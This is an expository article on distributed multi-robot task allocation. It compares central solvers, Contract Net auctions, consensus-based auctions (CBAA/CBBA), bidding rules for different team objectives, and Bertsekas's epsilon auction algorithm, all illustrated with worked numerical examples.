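# Distributed goal assignment by auction and agreement: objectives, trade-offs and robustness

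## The problem: several agents, several goals and no central planner

In distributed goal assignment, the members of a team decide among themselves who will pursue which goal, without a central planner. The team may consist of warehouse robots, search drones or computer programs that divide up a workload, and each member can exchange messages only with the members near it. In one family of methods, members bid for goals and then pass messages between neighbours until they agree on who made the highest bid for each goal. Roboticists usually call this problem "multi-robot task allocation".

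### Agents, goals and benefits

An agent is anything that can take on a goal and send messages. A goal is a place to reach or a job to do; most of the literature calls it a task. Each pairing of an agent with a goal has a benefit, a number that measures how much the pairing is worth to the team. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, compute it as the expected quality of the work minus its expected cost, with zero for any robot that cannot do the job or whose expected cost exceeds the expected quality. A robot that would do a job with quality 20 at cost 10 and one that would do it with quality 15 at cost 5 both have a benefit of 10, so the team has no reason to favour either. Quality and cost are estimated from noisy sensors, so the "best assignment" is the best only according to the team's estimates.

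An assignment is conflict-free if no goal has more than one agent, even if some goals have none. Lott and Honary (2026) use a stricter condition to measure the quality of a plan in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, requiring every target to appear in exactly one robot's route.

In the simplest case each agent takes at most one goal. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Write cᵢⱼ for the benefit of giving goal j to agent i, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if agent i takes goal j and 0 if it does not. The problem is then to

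maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

while each agent's x values add up to at most 1 and each goal's x values add up to at most 1.

Things get much harder when an agent can take several goals and visit them in turn. A single table of benefits no longer describes the situation, because the worth of a goal depends on what else the agent is doing: a delivery next door to one already on the route costs almost nothing extra. The team has to choose routes as well as owners. Truck routing, in which a firm sends vehicles from a depot to its customers, is a special case, as Aziz, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots*, point out. Gerkey and Matarić place the several-goal problem among those that computer scientists call strongly NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that always finds the best answer without the computing time exploding as the problem grows. (Goals that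 need several agents at once, such as lifting a heavy crate, raise a separate problem of forming groups.)

### Three agents and three goals

Agents that choose alone get in each other's way. Brunet (2008), in *Consensus-Based Auctions for Decentralized Task Assignment*, illustrates this with two drones and two jobs. Each drone picks the job closest to it, both pick the same one, and the other job goes undone. A slightly larger case has room for more kinds of mistake. Take three agents, A, B and C, with these benefits for three goals:

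| Agent | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 3 |

If each agent goes for its own largest number, A and B both head for goal 1, C heads for goal 2, and goal 3 gets nobody. There are six ways to give each agent a goal of its own:

| Assignment | Sum | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A2, B1, C3 | 9 + 9 + 3 | 21 |
| A1, B2, C3 | 10 + 3 + 3 | 16 |
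| A1, B3, C2 | 10 + 1 + 5 | 16 |
| A3, B1, C2 | 2 + 9 + 5 | 16 |
| A2, B3, C1 | 9 + 1 + 4 | 14 |
| A3, B2, C1 | 2 + 3 + 4 | 9 |

The best assignment sends A to goal 2, B to goal 1 and C to goal 3, for a total of 21.

Assigning the largest benefit first removes the conflict but doesn't give the best total. The largest is A's 10 for goal 1. Among the remaining agents and goals, the largest is C's 5 for goal 2, which leaves B with goal 3 for a benefit of 1 and gives a total of 16. The mistake is assigning goal 1 to A. A would lose only 1 by moving from goal 1 to goal 2, while B would lose 6 by the same move, so goal 1 should go to B even though A is better at it. Choosing the largest benefit finds the best agent for goal 1 but ignores how good each agent's alternatives are.

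Gerkey and Matarić found the largest-number-first rule, or a close variant, in several well-known robot architectures and robot soccer teams. In the worst case the rule achieves only half of the best possible total, but they cite anecdotal evidence that it works extremely well on the problems robots face in practice.

### Neighbours, rounds and diameter

Now suppose the three agents stand in a line, A–B–C, with A and C out of each other's radio range. Two agents are neighbours if they can exchange messages directly, so B has two neighbours and A and C have one each. A round is one pass of bidding followed by one exchange of messages between neighbours. Information moves one hop per round, so a number that starts at C reaches B after one round and A after two.

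The network diameter is the largest number of hops a message needs to travel between any two agents. It is 2 for the line A–B–C. It would be 1 if all three were in range of one another, and 99 for a hundred robots along a pipeline, each in range only of its immediate neighbours.

Diameter limits speed because an agent's right choice can depend on a number at the far end of the network. If C's benefit for goal 2 were 12 instead of 5, the best total would be 23, with C on goal 2, and A would have to avoid that goal. A can't tell this from its own row of the table or from B's, so it needs at least two rounds to find out, whatever method the team uses.

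### One solver for the whole team

Without the communication problem, one computer could collect all nine numbers, work out the answer and send each agent its goal. Checking every possible assignment is feasible for three agents, but the number of assignments grows factorially. Ten agents and ten goals allow more than 3.6 million assignments, and twenty of each allow more than two billion billion.

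The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, avoids the enumeration. It attaches a number to every agent and every goal so that, for any pair, the two numbers add up to at least the pair's benefit. An assignment uses each agent and each goal at most once, so its total benefit cannot exceed the sum of all the numbers. The method adjusts the numbers and the assignment until the total benefit equals this sum, which proves that the assignment is the best possible.

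In the example, agents A, B and C can have the numbers 7, 6 and 3, and goals 1, 2 and 3 the numbers 3, 2 and 0. For every agent and goal, the two numbers add up to at least the benefit of that pair (for A and goal 1, 7 + 3 = 10, exactly the benefit). All six numbers add up to 21, so no assignment can have a total benefit above 21, and A2, B1, C3 reaches it. The numbers on the goals behave like prices, and auctions with prices find such numbers through bidding.

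With m agents and n goals, the Hungarian method takes time proportional to mn². Gerkey and Matarić tested it on a 700 MHz Pentium III, a modest machine even in 2004. It solved problems with tens of robots in less than a millisecond and problems with 300 robots and 300 goals in less than a second. So when each agent takes one goal, computing time is a poor reason to avoid a central solver. Assigning several goals to each agent is harder, but the difficulty is in the problem itself, and spreading the work over the team does not remove it.

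The better reasons for avoiding a central solver have to do with the network. A central solver is a single point of failure, so if it stops, planning stops for everyone. Vehicles have to stay in contact with it, which limits how far they can go. It also adds delay, since news of a change has to travel to the solver and new orders have to travel back. If the solver is on A in the line A–B–C, C's numbers take two hops to reach it and C's orders take two more to return. If B breaks down in the meantime, C gets no orders even though it still works. Moving the solver to B halves the wait, but then if B breaks down, the team loses both the solver and the only link between A and C.

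How much this matters depends on the team. Brunet grants that a ground server lets the vehicles be smaller and cheaper, because the heavy computing stays on the ground. Gerkey and Matarić judge that for fewer than about 200 robots, a central method in which every robot broadcasts its benefits is probably better, even though an auction usually needs far fewer messages. Dias, Zlot and colleagues (2005), in *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination*, also recommend central planning for small teams, and for settings that change little or where up-to-date information about the whole team is easy to get. A dozen robots in one room with good radio should probably use a central solver. Doing without one makes more sense as the team spreads out, links fail and the benefits change while messages are in transit.

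### Sharing everything

A team can do without the central machine by having every agent solve the whole problem. Each agent sends its information to all the others, runs the same solver, and carries out its own part of the answer. If all the agents have the same inputs and the solver breaks ties the same way on each, they get the same answer, and the team still gets the full 21.

The agents' inputs have to match, though. Suppose B's benefit for goal 1 has just risen from 3 to 9, and the message with the new value has reached C but not A. B and C compute the right assignment, which sends A to goal 2, B to goal 1 and C to goal 3. A still has the old value, and this one out-of-date entry in its table of nine is enough to change its answer. On A's numbers, the right assignment is worth only 15, and the two best, each worth 16, both send A to goal 1. So A and B both go to goal 1, C goes to goal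 3, and nobody goes to goal 2, which was worth 9 to the team.

Engineers therefore put an agreement stage in front of the solver. The agents exchange and average their estimates of where the targets and vehicles are, and what state each is in, until they share one picture, which this literature calls situational awareness. Brunet objects that this can take a long time and a great deal of data, and a slow radio link makes both worse. An earlier design, Robust Decentralized Task Assignment, did not require identical pictures. Each agent drew up several candidate plans from its own picture, sent them to the rest of the team, and chose among all the plans it had received. Each agent still had to wait for plans from every other member. Later work has found ways to cut the traffic when every agent solves the same problem, and this approach remains a serious rival to bidding.

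### One agent as auctioneer

In the other older approach, each agent keeps its information to itself and sends only bids. This approach goes back to the Contract Net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith introduced in *The Contract Net* (1977) and specified in full in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). Smith was writing about networks of computers, and his worked example is a set of sensor stations that track vehicle traffic.

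A station with a job to hand out becomes the manager of that job. It broadcasts an announcement that includes a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Stations that qualify rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract. In Smith's example, station 25 needs signal data from its area and requests bids from stations with sensors. Station 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and the award specifies which two to use. The roles are temporary. A station can manage one job while it works on another, and a contractor can split its job and auction the parts. A late bid does little harm because, at worst, a less suitable station wins the contract.

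Because one manager picks one winner, two agents cannot both end up with the same goal, even if they have different information about the world. This is an advantage over sharing all information, and robot builders adopted the idea. Gerkey and Matarić describe MURDOCH, which gives each new goal to the fittest free robot. When goals arrive one at a time and robots cannot switch later, this rule always achieves at least a third of what perfect hindsight would have achieved, and no rule under the same restrictions has a better guarantee. Dias and Stentz (2003), in *TraderBots*, made the robots profit-seeking traders and let small groups plan centrally for a while when that would save effort.

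The total value these auctions achieve depends heavily on the order of sale. Suppose an auctioneer sells the three goals in the example one at a time, each to the highest bidder that is still free. If goal 1 is sold before goal 2, A buys it for 10 and the total is 16. If goal 2 is sold before goal 1, A buys goal 2 for 9, B gets goal 1, and the total is 21. Three of the six possible orders give 16 and the other three give 21, but an auctioneer who sees bids for only one goal at a time cannot tell which total its order will give.

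The more serious weakness is that all the bids have to reach the auctioneer. Smith assumed a network in which every station could send messages to every other, but a team of drones over rough country does not have one. If A holds the auction in the line A–B–C, C's bids have to pass through B and arrive before the deadline. Some designers avoid the relaying by inviting only the auctioneer's direct neighbours. With A as auctioneer, that excludes C, and even the best division between A and B yields 18 and leaves goal 3 unassigned. In 2005 Dias and colleagues, who had built such markets, pointed out another drawback, which is that they lacked guarantees about how good the resulting assignments would be.

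### Agreeing on the bids

Between 2008 and 2009, Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How at MIT combined the two older approaches. Sharing all information works on almost any network, because neighbours can relay it, but the agents must agree about the world. Auctions work even when agents disagree about the world, but bids need a route to the auctioneer. The MIT method uses bids without an auctioneer. Each agent bids using its own information and keeps a list of the highest bid it has heard of for each goal. Neighbours exchange lists and update them, and an agent gives up a goal when it finds a bid higher than its own.

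The agents therefore have to agree on much less. In the example, the full table of benefits has nine entries, while the list of winning bids has three, each with the bidder's name. With a hundred agents and a hundred goals, the table has ten thousand entries and the list has a hundred. The highest bid for a goal doesn't depend on the route the bids take through the network, so the lists can spread even if links drop out and return and the agents are never all in contact at once.

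The idea appeared in 2008 in Brunet's thesis and in a conference paper by Choi, Brunet and How, *Consensus-Based Auction Approaches for Decentralized Task Assignment*. The journal version, *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009), presents two algorithms with proofs: CBAA, in which each agent wins at most one goal, and CBBA, in which an agent can build up a list of several. Under stated conditions on the benefits, both algorithms always reach a conflict-free assignment with a guaranteed minimum total benefit.

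Researchers still use them as benchmarks. Lott and Honary included CBAA and an asynchronous descendant of CBBA among the six methods they compared in 2026, on 500 matched problems under 25 communication conditions. Neither had the shortest routes when communication was poor. A method in which every robot runs the Hungarian method for itself was among the best on that measure.

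## What the team is trying to maximise

The three-agent table listed the benefits, but a robot team usually has to compute them from distances and travel times, and different formulas can assign the same robots to different goals. Suppose robot A is at position 0 on a line and robot B is at position 9, with goals at positions 2 and 5. Both travel one unit of distance per unit of time, and neither has to return to its start. To save energy, A should take both goals, because it passes position 2 on its way to 5. The team then travels 5 units and B stays where it is. To finish sooner, A should take the goal at 2 and B the goal at 5. The team then travels 6 units but finishes at time 4 instead of time 5.

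### Five objectives

Lᵢ is the length of agent i's route, tⱼ is the time when an agent reaches goal j, and m is the number of goals.

| Objective | Formula | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ | Goals of unequal worth |
| Total distance | minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ | Planetary exploration |
| Makespan | minimise the largest Lᵢ | Mine clearing, surveillance |
| Average waiting time | minimise (1/m) Σⱼ tⱼ | Search and rescue |
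| Time-discounted reward | maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ λⱼ^(tⱼ) cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ | Goals that lose value with delay |

The uses listed for distance, makespan and waiting time come from Dias, Jones, Kalra and colleagues (2006), in *Tutorial on Auction-Based Agent Coordination at AAAI 2006*. Makespan is the time until the last agent finishes, which depends on the longest route if all agents move at the same speed. A team that cannot complete every goal may also maximise the number it completes, an option Aziz and colleagues list. This is the same as maximising total benefit when every goal has a benefit of 1.

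Choi, Brunet and How used the time-discounted formula with CBBA, their algorithm for assigning several goals to each agent. cᵢⱼ is the value of goal j if agent i reaches it immediately, and λⱼ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast that value decays. With λ = 0.9, a goal worth 10 yields 8.1 if an agent arrives at time 2 and 5.9 at time 5. The formula has no separate term for fuel, so a long trip lowers the team's total only by making agents arrive later.

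The two robots can divide the two goals in four ways. The last column assumes that each goal is worth 10 and λ is 0.9.

| Who takes which goal | Total distance | Makespan | Average wait | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes both | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 14.0 |
| A takes 2, B takes 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 14.7 |
| B takes both | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 11.3 |
| A takes 5, B takes 2 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 10.7 |

Only total distance favours sending A to both. The other three objectives agree here but can differ. For example, a plan that reaches two goals at times 1 and 9 has the same average wait, 5, as a plan that reaches both at time 5. Makespan favours the second plan, 5 against 9, while discounted reward favours the first, 12.9 against 11.8, because the very early arrival more than makes up for the very late one. With equal rewards and λ close to 1, discounting ranks plans almost exactly as average waiting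 time does. With a steep discount, a plan can score well even if it leaves somebody waiting a long time.

### How the bids select the objective

A *sequential single-item auction* sells one goal per round. In *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006), every robot bids a cost for each unsold goal, and the lowest of all the bids wins the goal it was made for. The robots then bid again on the remaining goals. The bids determine the order of sale, which the auctioneer chose in the earlier auctions. If every robot hears every bid, each can find the lowest itself, so no auctioneer is needed.

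What a robot should bid is still open. It could bid the *added length*, which is how much longer its route would become if it won the goal, or the *whole route*, which is the total length of its route including the new goal. Here is the line example under both rules.

| Round | Bid | Added length | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A for the goal at 2 | **2** | **2** |
| 1 | A for the goal at 5 | 5 | 5 |
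| 1 | B for the goal at 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | B for the goal at 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | A for the goal at 5 | **3** | 5 |
| 2 | B for the goal at 5 | 4 | **4** |

In round 1 neither robot has a goal yet, so both rules give the same bids, and A wins the goal at 2 with a bid of 2. In round 2 only the goal at 5 is left, and taking it would lengthen A's route from 2 to 5. Under the added-length rule A bids 3, beats B's bid of 4 and gets both goals, for a total distance of 5 and a makespan of 5. Under the whole-route rule A bids 5 and B wins with 4, so each robot gets one goal, for a total distance of 6 and a makespan of 4. Only the bidding rule differs between the two auctions, and each rule finds the best plan for its own objective.

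Tovey, Lagoudakis and colleagues (2005), in *The Generation of Bidding Rules for Auction-Based Robot Coordination*, proposed the first systematic way to derive a bidding rule from a team objective. In each round the team should make the sale that raises its cost least, so each robot bids the increase in team cost that its own win would cause. Robots don't need to know each other's routes to make this comparison. If the cost is total distance, the other routes don't change, so the increase is just the bidder's added length. If the cost is makespan, the new makespan is the longer of the old makespan and the bidder's new route. The old makespan is the same for every bidder, so each robot can bid the length of its whole new route, and the lowest bid always gives the smallest increase. For average waiting time, a robot bids the increase in the sum of its own arrival times. A would bid 5 for the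 second goal, because it would arrive there at time 5 and its earlier arrival at time 2 would not change. B would bid 4, so B wins again.

Discounted reward works the same way, except that each bid is the reward the goal would add and the highest bid wins. A wins the goal at 2 with a bid of 8.1, and then B wins the goal at 5 with a bid of 6.6 against A's 5.9.

### Worst cases

In *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*, Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues (2005) worked out how far the results of such auctions can be from optimal. They analysed six bidding rules against each of three objectives: total distance, makespan and average waiting time. Three of the rules are the ones above. The other three, called tree rules, replace the shortest route, which is NP-hard to compute, with the shortest network of links that joins the robot to its goals. The robot then turns the network into a route.

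Total distance is the only objective with a guarantee that stays fixed as the problem grows. If each robot bids the distance a goal would add to its route, the team travels at most twice the shortest possible total. The proof assumes that the terrain is known, that the distance between two places is the same for every robot and in both directions, and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

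Koenig and colleagues sketch the argument, which compares the auction with a network of links. At any point in the auction, find the shortest link from a place some robot already covers (its start, or a goal it has won) to an unsold goal. That robot could drive out along the link and back, so its bid for the goal, and therefore the winning bid, is at most twice the link's length. Over all the rounds, these links add up to no more than the shortest network that connects every goal to some robot. The best possible routes also connect every goal to some robot, so they are at least as long as that network, and the auction's routes are at most twice as long in total as the best possible ones. The bound still holds when robots use a quick approximation for their bids, trying the new goal at each place in the existing route and keeping the one that adds the least distance.

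The true worst case lies between 1.5 and 2. The lower figure comes from an example with a robot, a goal, a second robot and a second goal on a line, in that order and one unit apart. Each robot could take the goal to its right, for a total of 2. But the second robot is equally close to both goals. If it wins the first goal, it also wins the second, with a bid of 2 against the first robot's 3, and drives 3 units in all, which is 1.5 times as far. Moving the goals slightly gives the same assignment without a tie.

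For makespan, the bound grows with the number of robots, n. *Optimized Algorithms for Multi-Agent Routing* (Kishimoto and Sturtevant, 2008) gives it as 2n for the tree rules. In the 2006 tutorial, the best bound for average waiting time grows in proportion to the number of goals, m. Both follow from the factor of 2 for total distance. The longest route can't exceed the total distance, the auction's total is at most twice the shortest total, and the shortest total is at most n times the best makespan. So even added-length bids keep the makespan within 2n times the best. Similarly, no goal waits longer than the total distance, and the shortest total is at most the sum of all waits in the best plan, so the average wait is at most 2m times the best.

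These guarantees are weak. With ten robots, the makespan could in principle be twenty times the optimum. The tutorial also gives counterexamples showing that no constant bound exists for the whole-route and arrival-time rules.

Auctioning all the goals at once would be even worse. Suppose ten robots stand in a row facing a row of ten goals, with each robot 100 units from the goal opposite it and neighbouring goals 1 unit apart. If each goal has its own separate auction, each robot wins the goal opposite it and the team travels 1,000 units, although one robot could visit all ten goals in 109. In the sequential auction, the first winner can bid just 1 unit for the next goal.

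### Typical performance, and what has improved

Actual results are much better than the bounds. The 2006 tutorial gives this comparison for two robots and ten scattered goals on a 51 × 51 map.

| Bid | Total distance | Longest route | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added length | 193.5 | 168.5 | 79.2 |
| Whole route | 219.2 | 125.8 | 61.4 |
| Added arrival times | 219.2 | 128.5 | 59.1 |
| Best possible | 189.2 | 109.3 | 55.5 |

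Each bidding rule does best on its own objective. Added-length bids come within about 2% of the shortest total distance but leave the longest route 54% over the best. Whole-route bids cut that excess to 15% but add 16% to the total distance. Across the tutorial's experiments, most results were within 1.4 times the optimum.

The factor of 2 doesn't seem to have changed. *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023) still cites it for total distance, but examines how much each cost can change before the auction produces a different assignment. In the line example, B loses the second round by 4 to 3, so B could start anywhere beyond position 8 without changing the outcome. This is useful when the distances are estimates.

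Progress has come in average quality. *Agent Coordination with Regret Clearing* (Koenig, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) changes which goal the auction sells next. It sells the goal with the biggest gap between the best and second-best bids, where a wrong award would do the most harm, rather than the goal with the best bid. In the three-agent table, the gaps are 1 for goal 1, 4 for goal 2 and 1 for goal 3, so A gets goal 2 first, then B gets goal 1 and C gets goal 3. This reaches the maximum of 21, compared with 16 when the highest benefit is sold first. In the paper's experiments, the change lowered team costs in three of four combinations of objective and capacity limit.

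*Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach in which agents bid on groups of goals. The method links each goal to its nearest neighbour, which divides the goals into short chains. An agent can claim all or part of a chain, or take one from another agent by making a lower bid. Across 4,000 simulated worlds with 5 to 20 robots, the shortest possible total route length was, at the median, about 97% of this method's total and 81–84% of CBBA's, so CBBA's routes were roughly a fifth longer than necessary.

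Rodriguez and colleagues blame CBBA's method of valuing goals one by one. I am cautious about this explanation because sequential auctions also assign goals one by one, and they came within a few percent in older, smaller tests. Every robot in the 2026 simulations could also communicate with every other, which is the easy case for any distributed method.

### Why makespan is not a sum

Total benefit adds up one number for each assigned agent-goal pair. Makespan can't be broken down this way, because the amount a trip adds to it depends on what the other agents are doing. Suppose A drives 5 units to take the goal at 5. If B has nothing to do, the makespan rises from 0 to 5. If B already holds the goal at 2, its route is 7 units long, and A's trip adds nothing to the makespan.

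This is why guarantees for total benefit don't carry over. CBBA's guarantee of at least half the best total benefit needs diminishing marginal gains, so a goal must never become worth more because of goals already assigned. Here A's trip hurt the team's objective less once B had a goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) points out that many realistic problems break this condition, and that agents who rely on local agreement may then fail to settle. Total distance breaks it too, because the length that the goal at 5 added to A's route fell from 5 to 3 once A held the goal at 2. Discounted reward is safer, because an extra stop can only delay an arrival.

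Even the shortest possible total doesn't ensure a short makespan. Suppose the ten robots in the row are moved closer, so that each is 1 unit from its own goal, and the goals are 0.9 apart. The robot at one end is slightly nearer to its goal than the others are to theirs. With added-length bids, it wins that goal, then bids 0.9 for the next one, beating the bid of 1 from the robot opposite, and wins the remaining goals in the same way. The total is about 9.1, which is the shortest possible. The makespan is also about 9.1, but it would be 1 if each robot went to its own goal.

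### Workload balance

Minimising total distance normally leaves some robots idle. B does nothing in the line example. Rodriguez and colleagues show an optimal plan for 10 robots and 25 goals in which several robots never move, and they leave the balance between distance and idleness to future work. An operator may mind because one robot drains its battery while the rest sit charged, and if the busy one breaks down, all the work stops.

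Minimising makespan usually spreads the work, but it limits only the longest route. If one goal is 50 units from the nearest robot, the makespan is at least 50 however the team divides the other goals, and a plan that gives one robot 49 units and another none scores as well as an even split between them. Whole-route bids spread the work somewhat more evenly than the objective requires, because the auction compares the bidders' own routes even when neither would be the longest in the team.

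A team can also combine the two objectives by minimising w times the total distance plus 1 − w times the makespan. This sum is 5 for any w if A visits both goals and 4 + 2w if the robots split them, so splitting is better when w is below one half. Neither plan is better on both objectives, so someone has to decide how much fuel an hour saved is worth. Capping the number of goals per robot is a cruder method, but each robot can easily enforce the cap on its own.

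### Duplicated and neglected goals

The assignment problem allows *at most* one agent per goal. Koenig and colleagues instead require *at least* one robot per goal, so a plan fails if it misses a goal, but a second visit is only wasteful. Rodriguez and colleagues require *exactly* one.

The rule for how many times each goal is visited has to fit the objective. A team that minimises distance under "at most once" does best by not moving at all, so distance needs "at least once" or "exactly once". Total benefit works with "at most once" because an unvisited goal earns nothing.

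If every message is delivered, the best plan under "at least once" has no reason to send two robots to the same goal. The difference matters when messages are lost. Suppose a robot awards a goal to another and receives no acknowledgement. If it auctions the goal again, two robots may visit it, because only the acknowledgement may have been lost. If it assumes the award arrived, possibly none will. In an experiment from the 2006 tutorial, robots had 23 goals to visit. With no messages lost, they completed 21 on average, with a route length of 121 metres. With 60% of messages lost, they recorded 25.3 completions, so some were repeats, and the route length rose to 162 metres.

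Whether those extra 41 metres were worthwhile depends on the goals. Searching a collapsed building twice uses some battery, which is a small loss compared with the life that may be lost if nobody searches it. Duplication is much worse when the act must not happen twice, as with a dose of medicine, or when two drones would meet in the same narrow airspace. For the cases in between, a rough calculation helps. If a goal is worth 100 and there is a 10% chance that its owner never arrives, a backup visit is worth up to 10 units of travel. When the backup needs less travel than that, a team that insists on conflict-free assignments saves fuel but loses more in expected goal value.

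## Auctions with prices

In the three-agent example, assigning the largest benefit first sent A to goal 1, because that rule ignores how good each agent's alternatives are. Prices supply this information. If B strongly prefers goal 1 and bids up its price, goal 2 becomes the better choice for A. A can work this out from its own row of benefits and the current prices, without seeing B's row. Dimitri Bertsekas described an algorithm based on this idea in *A Distributed Algorithm for the Assignment Problem* (1979) and developed it in *The auction algorithm* (1988). The algorithm handles the case in which each agent takes one goal and the team maximises total benefit.

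### Net values and bids

Every goal has a price, usually zero at the start. An agent's *net value* for a goal is its benefit minus the price. An agent that has no goal makes a bid in three steps:

1. It computes its net value cᵢⱼ − pⱼ for every goal j, where pⱼ is the goal's price.
2. It picks the goal with the highest net value, v, and notes the second-highest net value, w.
3. It raises the price of the goal it picked by v − w + ε and takes the goal. If another agent held the goal, that agent loses it and has to bid again.

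The gap v − w is the most an agent could add to the price of its first choice before its second choice became equally good. Each bid also includes a small extra amount, epsilon (ε), fixed in advance, so it raises the price by at least ε. The auction ends when every agent has a goal.

Here is the running example with epsilon at 0.25. The bold number is the bidder's highest net value.

| Bid | Agent | Net values for goals 1, 2, 3 | Raise | Prices after the bid | Assignment |
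|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | **10**, 9, 2 | 1 + 0.25 | 1.25, 0, 0 | A1 |
| 2 | B | **7.75**, 3, 1 | 4.75 + 0.25 | 6.25, 0, 0 | B1 |
| 3 | A | 3.75, **9**, 2 | 5.25 + 0.25 | 6.25, 5.5, 0 | A2, B1 |
| 4 | C | −2.25, −0.5, **3** | 3.5 + 0.25 | 6.25, 5.5, 3.75 | A2, B1, C3 |

After four bids the team has the best assignment, with a total of 21. A's first bid is low because goal 2 is a good alternative for it. B has no good alternative, so it bids much more, and A takes its alternative at a loss of only 1. The order of bidding matters less than when an auctioneer sold the goals one at a time, where half the possible orders gave a total of 16. If C bids first, the auction takes five bids instead of four and ends with the same assignment.

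The result does depend on epsilon. With epsilon at 6, the auction goes like this:

| Bid | Agent | Net values for goals 1, 2, 3 | Raise | Prices after the bid | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | **10**, 9, 2 | 1 + 6 | 7, 0, 0 | A1 |
| 2 | B | 2, **3**, 1 | 1 + 6 | 7, 7, 0 | A1, B2 |
| 3 | C | −3, −2, **3** | 5 + 6 | 7, 7, 11 | A1, B2, C3 |

This auction takes one fewer bid, but the total is only 16. A's opening bid raised the price of goal 1 so much that B took goal 2 instead, although B needed goal 1 more than A did. With this order of bidding, any epsilon below 5 would have kept the price of goal 1 low enough for B to outbid A.

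### Why epsilon cannot be zero

The running example would also finish with epsilon at zero, at prices of 6, 5 and 3, but some other problems would not. Bertsekas (1990), in *The Auction Algorithm for Assignment and Other Network Flow Problems*, gives a case with three agents and three goals, in which goals 1 and 2 are worth the same amount to everyone and goal 3 is worth nothing. Suppose goals 1 and 2 are worth 10 each, two agents already hold them, and all prices are zero. The third agent has a net value of 10 for both, so the gap between its best and second-best net values is zero, and it takes goal 2 without raising the price. The displaced agent is then in the same position and takes goal 2 back, and the two repeat this forever.

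With a positive epsilon, each of these bids raises the price of a contested goal. If epsilon is 1, the prices of goals 1 and 2 go from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (2, 1), (2, 3) and so on. After 12 or 13 bids both prices are about 10, and one of the agents takes the worthless goal.

The same thing happens in any problem with as many goals as agents, provided that every agent can take every goal. Once a goal has received a bid, it has a holder from then on, because an agent loses a goal only when another agent takes it. So while any agent is without a goal, at least one goal has never received a bid and is still at its starting price. Each bid raises the price of a contested goal, until an agent without a goal prefers one that has had no bids. When the last such goal receives a bid, every agent has a goal and the auction stops.

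### The n-epsilon bound

Epsilon makes the auction finish, but it also makes agents overbid slightly, so the team can lose some benefit. With n agents and n goals, the loss is at most n times epsilon.

The proof uses a condition that Bertsekas introduced in 1979, *epsilon-complementary slackness*. Let πᵢ be agent i's highest net value at the current prices, which is the largest of cᵢⱼ − pⱼ over all goals j. The condition is that every agent i that holds a goal j satisfies

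cᵢⱼ − pⱼ ≥ πᵢ − ε.

In words, no agent could gain more than epsilon by switching to another goal at current prices.

The auction satisfies this condition throughout. When an agent wins a goal, its net value for that goal falls from v to v − (v − w + ε) = w − ε, which is exactly ε below the net value of its second choice. The price of that goal cannot change while the agent holds it, since any new bid would take the goal away. The other prices can only rise, so the alternatives cannot improve.

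The benefit of a pair equals the agent's net value plus the goal's price, so it is at most πᵢ + pⱼ. These numbers therefore limit the total in the same way as the numbers in the Hungarian method:

total of any assignment ≤ Σᵢ πᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ.

This includes the best assignment. In the assignment that the auction reaches, the condition makes every pair's benefit at least πᵢ + pⱼ − ε. Adding these up gives

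total of the auction's assignment ≥ Σᵢ πᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ − nε ≥ best total − nε.

The final prices can therefore be used to judge the result. With epsilon at 0.25, the three prices add up to 15.5, and the agents' highest net values (3.75 for A, 2.75 for B and −0.5 for C) add up to 6. No assignment can have a total benefit above the sum of these, 21.5, and since all the benefits are whole numbers, none can be above 21. With epsilon at 6, the same sum is 28, which is too high to tell whether 16 is a good total.

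If all benefits are whole numbers, two different totals differ by at least 1. The auction's total is within nε of the best, so the auction finds the best total if ε is below 1/n. For benefits in steps of 0.1, ε has to be below 0.1/n. Bertsekas showed in 1979 that with equal numbers of agents and goals, ε only has to be below 1/(n − 1), and that this limit cannot be raised. In one of his examples, with three agents and three goals, the auction can end with a total of 6 when 7 is possible if ε is exactly 1/2.

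He also showed that any epsilon is safe if it is less than the difference between the best and second-best totals, divided by n − 1. In the running example those totals are 21 and 16, so any epsilon below 2.5 is safe, whatever the order of bidding. This limit is five times the general limit of one half, but a team would have to know the two best totals in advance to use it.

The team's total can fall after a bid. In the first table, B's bid lowers the total from 10 to 9, because B takes over a goal that A could do slightly better. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes that the algorithm's other objective, the sum of prices and best net values, can also get worse along the way. The proof that the auction converges relies on epsilon-complementary slackness, not on either objective improving with each bid.

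### Price wars and epsilon scaling

The number of bids depends on the size of the benefits as well as the size of the team. If C is the largest benefit, an auction that starts from zero prices needs at most n(C/ε + 1) bids, according to a theorem in *Optimal transport* (2020). For the running example with ε = 0.25, this bound is 123 bids, and the auction needed four.

The worst cases are *price wars*, in which several agents compete for a smaller number of almost equally good goals and raise the prices in tiny steps. The example with two good goals and a worthless one is a price war. It takes roughly C/ε bids, so with the good goals worth 10 and ε = 0.01, the three agents need about a thousand bids to settle which of them gets the worthless goal. Price wars are likely among similar robots that start from the same place, because their benefits for any distant goal are nearly identical.

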